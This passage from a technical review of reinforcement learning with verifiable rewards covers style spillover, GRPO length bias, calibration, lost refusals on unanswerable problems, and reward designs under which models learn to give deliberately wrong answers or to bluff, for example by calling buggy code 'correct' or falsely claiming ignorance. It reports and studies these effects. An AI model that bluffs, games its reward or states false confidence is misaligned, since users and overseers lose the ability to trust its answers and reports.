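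Bob never passes on A questions, so the style filter predicts the same takeover. A larger version of the experiment produced a result that the filter does not predict. It has six labels and twenty named policies, each of which answers questions with three of the labels and refuses the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answers all three. Selection on each prompt separately would have kept all ten policies that answer A questions in use on those questions. The model had learned a general preference for the name with the best record across the whole training set. Amplification may have contributed. These models are artificial, but real models also share parameters across prompts, so a style that helps on some problems can spread to others where it makes no difference.

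In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this kind of spillover with a model that can search the web and run Python. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. In some runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index label. Afterwards, adding the tag to grade-school mathematics problems raised the share of responses that included a search from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so scoring only the answers would barely have revealed the needless searches.

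Tags suggesting Python had little effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematics problems in training. The model's accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, so mathematics offered fewer successful tool uses for a tag to become associated with. But the same tags also had little effect when attached to the factual questions, increasing searching by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though they accompanied successful searches as reliably as the web-index tag did. The model's existing associations therefore influence what spreads, and covariance in the training data doesn't capture them. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

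### Evidence from personas

Oh and colleagues developed the style filter to study persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as, for example, a lawyer or a kindergartener. In-character answers can be less likely to pass. When told to answer as a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers up to 10. A verifier rejects this answer even though it is good role-play.

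The first test compared released models under 16 personas. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under its worst persona was 96% of its accuracy under its best, while the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 71%. A language-model judge also compared answers written in the kindergartener persona. It preferred Llama-3.1-8B's answers to those of the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50% of pairs, and Qwen3-32B's in 33%. These results fit the idea that RLVR makes models steadier and less expressive, but the evidence is only correlational because the model families differ in training data and in every stage of training. Qwen3-32B itself went through RLVR, whereas the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones. Size also matters, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy under its worst persona was 93% of its accuracy under its best.

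The controlled runs all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same grade-school mathematics problems. One run used ordinary RLVR. In another, called PerMix-RLVR, each problem came with a randomly chosen persona, while the reward still depended only on the answer. Selection then has to work among the styles that the model uses when it is in character. Judges scored the results on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark:

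| Measure | Before training | RLVR | PerMix-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Average of all five PersonaGym scores | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| MATH500 accuracy, average over personas | 42.5% | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| MATH500 accuracy, worst persona | 28.6% | 34.0% | 41.0% |

Ordinary RLVR lowered persona consistency by 0.13 points, and mixing in personas more than reversed the loss without lowering average accuracy on MATH500. But the loss is small, Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and the average PersonaGym score did not fall. Supervised training on written solutions to the same problems lowered consistency more, to 2.53. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the PersonaGym results, because it covers tasks where the right answer is the same for every persona, which isn't true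 of role-playing.

### Length bias in GRPO

Some drift comes from neither selection nor amplification but from the way the algorithm averages its updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens, so each token carries a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. In a group with two accepted and two rejected responses, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one response of each kind has 100 tokens and the other has 400, the weights are:

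| Response | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Accepted, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Rejected, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Rejected, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

The two accepted responses have the same advantage, but the short one gets four times the reinforcement per token. The long rejected response gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of the short rejected one. GRPO therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states that training only on correct samples tends to shorten responses, while training only on wrong ones tends to lengthen them. The net effect on average length depends on the mix of correct and wrong samples.

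Liu and colleagues propose a correction to GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's own length and drops the division by $\sigma$. They compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. The length division can't explain the growth that both methods share, but selection might, if longer reasoning passes more often.

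DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO builds, although PPO's formula does not include it.

DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same normalisation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares the two formulas and reports that, in GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones. The length bias would produce this pattern, but so would hard problems that lead to both long attempts and errors. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*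 (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has less bias but noisier gradients. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate.

### Telling the causes apart

One can predict before training which way selection should move an attribute's overall average by sampling many responses to each prompt from the untrained model and comparing the attribute's average in accepted and rejected responses. Selection should move the overall average towards the accepted one. The comparison has to be within prompts, because hard problems can make long responses look unsuccessful even if length helps on every problem. Tracking accepted responses separately can reveal changes that selection does not explain. If the step-by-step style in the example rose from 67% to 80% of accepted responses, selection on that prompt could not explain the rise,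 so the cause would have to be amplification, spillover from other prompts or a bias in the algorithm.

Predicting the size of each step is harder. One test concerns entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives a covariance rule under which entropy falls when likelier responses have higher advantages. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the predicted and actual changes in entropy from one training step to the next. It suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

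Zhao and colleagues varied the starting mixture of output formats, which helps to separate the effects of selection from those of amplification. One model settled on the less accurate of its two code formats, which selection by pass rate can't explain. Another abandoned the format it had used most, so amplification can't account for that result.

A control run with random rewards removes selection, because an attribute can covary with those rewards only by chance. Chen and colleagues observed that entropy still fell in such runs, and traced the fall to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) illustrates, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit never restricts its rise.

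Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Under random rewards, the share of answers with reasoning in Python code rose from 65% to over 90%. This model's answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, so correct rewards would also favour code, but the random-reward experiments show that code can spread even when rewards don't depend on correctness. Researchers disagree about why accuracy rose. Some attribute the gain to clipping, and others to test problems that the model had memorised. Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is enough, because they found gains in other model families too.

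*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports the opposite change in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where rewarding correct answers reduced the use of code on logic puzzles. Random rewards and rewards for format had no significant effect. Because code use fell only when the reward depended on correctness, selection is the more likely cause of this decline.

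## Confidence and admitting ignorance

A model that guesses correctly earns a reward of 1, the same as if it had worked the answer out. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with complete certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that this encourages overconfident guessing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns.

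Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, sort responses by whether the model expects to succeed and whether it does. An update based only on the outcome treats an overconfident failure the same as one the model expected. Zhang and colleagues consider overconfident failures the most harmful, because a model that expects to fail can retry or ask a person for help. Differences among rejected responses therefore matter for honesty about uncertainty, as do differences among accepted ones.

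### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

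The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the verdict $R$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - R_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.33. If it had stated 60% confidence each time, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.24.

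A model can have an ECE of 0 even when its confidence is uninformative, as in this example, where it gives right and wrong answers the same number. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### How confidence changes during training

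Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on correctness, and the researchers asked for a confidence only during testing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, made similar comparisons with Qwen3-8B. The table shows results before and after training on correctness alone:

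| Study | Training | Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| | Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| | Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
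| | Mathematics | General questions | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 |
| | Mathematics | Code | 45.5% → 49.5% | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| | Code | Code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.42 → 0.18 |
| | Code | Mathematics | 43.9% → 56.4% | 0.47 → 0.34 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) always fell on the kind of task used in training, but this can happen without the models becoming less confident. When a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE falls as accuracy rises if confidence stays the same.

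A model that gives 100% confidence for every answer has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.5. After training on HotpotQA, the model had an error rate of 37% on that dataset, an ECE and Brier score of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. On the six other datasets, its error rate was 46%, its ECE and Brier score were 0.46, and its AUROC was 0.50. It therefore seems to have given nearly 100% confidence almost every time, while its average confidence before training was at most about 93%. Its accuracy on the other datasets barely changed, so the extra confidence made its calibration there worse.

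Rewarding only correctness doesn't always drive stated confidence towards 100%. In Fan and colleagues' results, average confidence was at most about 91% after training on mathematics and 76% after training on code, when each model was tested on the kind of task it was trained on. These limits are the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error, which average confidence cannot exceed. Calibration error also fell when they tested the mathematics model on code and the code model on mathematics, and accuracy rose too.

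*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training on mathematics. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But the paper lists the same two overconfidence values as five-benchmark averages for confidence computed from token probabilities. Amplification tends to make a model settle on one way of answering, which raises token probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

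The confidence that the model stated in words changed differently. On the same five benchmarks, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.435 to 0.372. However, AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who relied on it to decide which answers to check would have been worse off.

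### Fewer refusals of unanswerable problems

Some problems have no answer, and the right response is to say so. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduces Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), a dataset of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or removing the question. One problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The answer is 7 if the list starts at 1, but several answers fit without that fact. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

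Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 ordinary mathematics problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax. These percentage drops are large partly because the models seldom refused early in training, when average refusal rates were at most about 20%.

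The style filter predicts this decline. All the training problems had answers, so refusing never earned a reward, and the filter removes styles that never earn one. The models then carried the habit of answering over to unanswerable problems, which the training data did not include.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose replacing 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, for which only "I don't know" earns a reward. This raised the three larger models' refusal rates on UMWP from 8% or less with ordinary training to between 79% and 85%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to refuse.

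Refusals also increased on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of them and its instruction-tuned version refused 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

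Mixing in unanswerable problems also doesn't change the reward for answerable problems that are too hard for the model, where "I don't know" still earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns 1. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems by hand and found that about 13% were faulty. Some of the faulty problems may still have had an answer, and training on those would reward the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

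### Confidence in frontier models

Recent measurements show large differences in calibration between released models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

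*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

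*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more favourable trend. When models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, the stated confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed better with their predictions than that of earlier models from the same companies. But this agreement measures consistency, and a consistent model can still be overconfident.

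In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave an estimate for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

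None of these comparisons includes the same model before RLVR, so they cannot show how much of the error comes from that stage.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the verdict minus the squared error of the confidence:

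$$r = R - (c - R)^2$$

Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward depends on the stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | RLCR reward if right | RLCR reward if wrong | Average RLCR reward | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

If the chance of being right is $p$, the average RLCR reward simplifies to

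$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 5% chance of success scores $-0.90$ on average if the model states full confidence and $0.0025$ if it states 5%. RLCR still slightly favours guessing over giving up, but only if the model states low confidence in the guess.

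After training on HotpotQA with RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on that dataset, compared with 0.37 after training with the binary reward. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the binary reward and 0.40 before training. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained with the binary reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

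Training a separate classifier to predict which answers are right worked almost as well. With the better of two classifiers, expected calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. This approach leaves the original model's answers unchanged but requires training and running a second large model.

### Rewards that favour deliberate errors

RLCR needs its correctness term because, with only the penalty $-(c-R)^2$, a model can always get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with this penalty alone on four datasets, and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them.

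The choice of penalty also affects whether a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score, $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence, gives a model an incentive to state its true chance of success, but it has no lower limit. If a right answer also earns a bonus of 1, a model with a 60% chance of success that reports it honestly earns −0.07 on average, but it could earn almost 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero. A larger bonus makes deliberate errors worthwhile on fewer problems but never removes the incentive completely, because the penalty for being right at a very low stated confidence is unlimited. If the score is bounded, a large enough bonus does remove it.

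Tan and colleagues give a general test. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting is optimal if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

With honest reporting, the average reward changes at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$ as the chance of success $p$ rises. A better chance of success never lowers the reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, it is enough to check that $f(0) \ge g(0)$:

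| Scheme | $f(c)$ | $g(c)$ | Deliberate errors earn more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | Never |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | Never |
| RLCR with double penalty | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | $p$ is below 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | $p$ is below about 65% |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | Never |

RLCR only just passes, because $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0. Any heavier weight on its penalty would make deliberate errors worthwhile on the hardest problems. The hybrid passes even though its penalty for confident errors is unbounded, so the score doesn't have to be bounded if the bonus for a right answer can vary with confidence. The first scheme also passes, but it gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

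Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy was:

| Scheme | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, where the model's chance of success was more often below the threshold. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on Big-Math, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty level, so models don't always learn to exploit a flawed reward. A sound reward can also lower accuracy for other reasons. The hybrid scored only 33% on the easier DeepMath problems,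 compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone.

### How GRPO can distort honest predictions

A training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Training with GRPO made the model extremely overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.29. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the error was 0.04 and accuracy was about the same.

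Dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO reinforce overconfident predictions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward for 0.9 is 0.12 higher than the reward for 0.8 if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so it is 0.04 lower on average. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the prediction with the higher reward always has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1. The prediction of 0.9 then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so GRPO reinforces it even though its average reward is lower.

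In this example, both predictions are about the same event. When a model answers ordinary questions, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the bias may differ. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training for event forecasting, shows that dividing by the standard deviation can also make predictions less extreme or shift probability between outcomes. Both AlphaBet's training method and Tan and colleagues' experiments leave out the division.

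### What the remedies cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for correctness and calibration creates a conflict. Confident answers are right more often, so training for accuracy raises confidence, while calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. However, their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as if it were fixed. By the covariance rule, one update raises accuracy on a prompt in proportion to $Z(1-Z)$. It raises average confidence in proportion to $Z(1-Z)$ times the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference is at most 1, so in this idealised case training for accuracy narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, or leaves it unchanged.

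An alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), updates the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. Reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. Confidence tokens get one based on how close the stated number is to a target, which combines the response's own correctness with the group's average accuracy.

DCPO measures closeness by absolute error, and Tan and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that honest confidence is optimal. Suppose 60% of the answers in a group are right, the target weights the two parts equally, and the model cannot tell which answers are right. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model minimises its average error by always stating 0.8 instead of the honest 0.6.

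The table compares both methods with training on correctness alone:

| Method | Study | Test | Change in accuracy, points | ECE, correctness only → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | −0.9 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | −0.2 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| RLCR | Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | −0.9 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| RLCR | Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | +1.2 | 0.32 → 0.14 |
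| RLCR | Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | −2.4 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| RLCR | Fan and colleagues | Code | −2.8 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| DCPO | Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | +3.4 | 0.37 → 0.13 |
| DCPO | Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | +0.5 | 0.32 → 0.12 |
| DCPO | Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | +1.6 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| DCPO | Fan and colleagues | Code | −0.5 | 0.18 → 0.15 |

DCPO loses little or no accuracy in any of these comparisons, while RLCR's results range from a small gain to a loss of almost three points. Ma and colleagues found a 3.4-point advantage for DCPO, but it depends on the prompt. Their GRPO model scored 57.4% when asked to state its confidence and 60.4% when not asked, so DCPO's 60.8% is only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. DCPO's effect on calibration is also less reliable. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics runs, its calibration was no better than GRPO's.

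*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) makes three more comparisons between RLCR and the binary reward, using Qwen3-8B. RLCR was 5 points more accurate on medical diagnosis, but 2 points less accurate on both incomplete HotpotQA questions and short programming tasks.

Replacing 10% of the training data with unanswerable problems lowered average accuracy on Shi and colleagues' five mathematics tests by 2.0 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. The largest single loss was 10 points, on a test with only 40 problems. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. This loss is similar to RLCR's in its worst results, but the model learns to spot faulty problems rather than to estimate its chances of solving sound ones.

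All of these methods can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model states. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Rarely stated levels change slowly, as rare answers do. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on its own responses, replacing the stated confidence with a better estimate and representing all levels equally. When RLCR followed this step, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions, and accuracy rose by almost two points on both.

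Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reads a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. When each model answers only the half of the mathematics problems on which it is most confident, 98.6% of answers are right with CREDO, compared with 95.8% with DCPO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with GRPO. The untrained model scores 71.2%, so even training on correctness alone made confidence more useful for choosing which problems to answer, largely because the model was right more often.

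Zhang and colleagues keep the original reward and change how much each response counts. The model predicts whether its response will succeed, and training gives extra weight to the responses it predicted wrongly. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that failed fell from 75% to 34% during training with their baseline method, and from 73% to 24% with double weight on wrong predictions. Double weight also raised average accuracy one point above the baseline. Giving extra weight to random responses raised accuracy by more than two points, but 33% of predicted successes still failed, so the benefit of targeting wrong predictions was better calibration.

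## Claims the verifier cannot check

An answer key shows whether a confident answer was right, so a trainer can measure and penalise overconfidence. Some claims can't be checked this way. Tests can show that a program is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove that it is right, so a model that calls a buggy program correct can earn a reward when the tests miss the bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when such rewards train a model to bluff.

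In one code-review task, a model reads a function and judges it "correct" or "buggy". A "correct" verdict earns a reward $b$ without any check. A "buggy" verdict must include a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and earns $r$ if the verifier confirms it. When the function is buggy, the model can therefore always earn $b$ by falsely answering "correct", while attempting a counterexample earns $r$ only with probability $p$.

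### The payment threshold

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ responses in a GRPO group for a buggy program are bluffs and the rest are attempts. A bluff earns $b$ and an attempt earns $pr$ on average. Subtracting the group's average reward gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

In every group that contains both kinds of response, training favours the attempts if $pr$ is greater than $b$, and the bluffs if it is smaller. The simple prediction is that training preserves honesty if $pr/b > 1$.

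With $p = 0.77$ and $b = 1$, $r$ must exceed $1/0.77$, or about 1.30, for an attempt to earn more than a bluff on average. If $r$ is 1.2, an attempt earns 0.92 on average. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.04 and each attempt −0.04. If $r$ is 1.5, an attempt earns 1.16 on average, and the expected advantages become −0.08 for each bluff and +0.08 for each attempt.

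This calculation and Bottman and Oblomkov's training both leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by $r-b$, and dividing by that small spread gives the attempts a large boost. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with the division, a model with $p = 0.77$ would need $r$ only slightly above $b$, but they did not test this in training.

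### Three settings

Most of the experiments use logic puzzles, in which a model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The other settings are code review and grade-school mathematics:

| | Logic puzzles | Code review | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which bluffing is possible | Goals that do not follow | Buggy programs | All problems |
| Bluff, which earns $b$ | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Correct" | "I don't know" |
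| Attempt, which can earn $r$ | "Underivable", with a list of everything that follows | "Buggy", with a counterexample | A numerical answer |

Half of the programs are correct solutions to short Python tasks, and the other half contain one small change that makes them fail a hidden test. One buggy function, meant to compute a term of an arithmetic progression, has `n - 2` instead of `n - 1`. The call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` returns 7 instead of 9, so the verifier accepts it as a counterexample.

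In the mathematics setting, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward doesn't change the advantages, and gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The threshold is then $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, or 2.34 for a model that is right 70.1% of the time. Above this threshold, the model should learn to claim ignorance falsely. With a penalty of four times the threshold, both runs ended with "I don't know" on at least 99% of test problems, including every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of a quarter of the threshold, the models answered "I don't know" on 1% to 3% of test problems.

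Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as surviving if the model gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and as collapsed if it does so on at most 20%. Among the ratios at which all runs had the same outcome, the table shows those closest to the threshold. Two of the starting models had first gone through a phase that rewarded only verified answers, and that phase raised $p$.

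| Starting model | $p$ | All runs collapse at $pr/b$ | All runs survive at $pr/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after the verified-only phase | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after the verified-only phase | 0.77 | None observed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
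| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. But most of these limits rest on a single run, and the code results leave a wide gap. The models have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps.

Bottman and Oblomkov also designed the rewards so that bluffing earned credit. In the logic puzzles, the verifier could have required proof of both verdicts, and in code review, it could have run the hidden tests before rewarding "correct". The experiments therefore show when such rewards produce bluffing, but not how common such rewards are in practice. Some trainers do use similar ones, rewarding "I don't know", and some give partial credit for a counterexample in the right format even if it doesn't work.

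### Pressure from correct programs

Half of the programs are correct, and training reinforces the verdict "correct" on those. Because the model judges every program with the same parameters, it also becomes more likely to call buggy programs correct.

To include this effect, let $h_i$ be the probability that the model calls program $i$ buggy. The expected update toward "buggy" from a group of responses is proportional to $h_i(1-h_i)$ times the difference in average reward between "buggy" and "correct". That difference is $p_i r - b$ on a buggy program and $-b$ on a correct one. The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same verdict.

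To first order, an update on one program moves the verdict on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Bottman and Oblomkov replace these products with averages. An average training step then makes honest verdicts on buggy programs more likely if

$$\tilde p\cdot\frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The correction $\kappa$ measures the pull of the correct programs:

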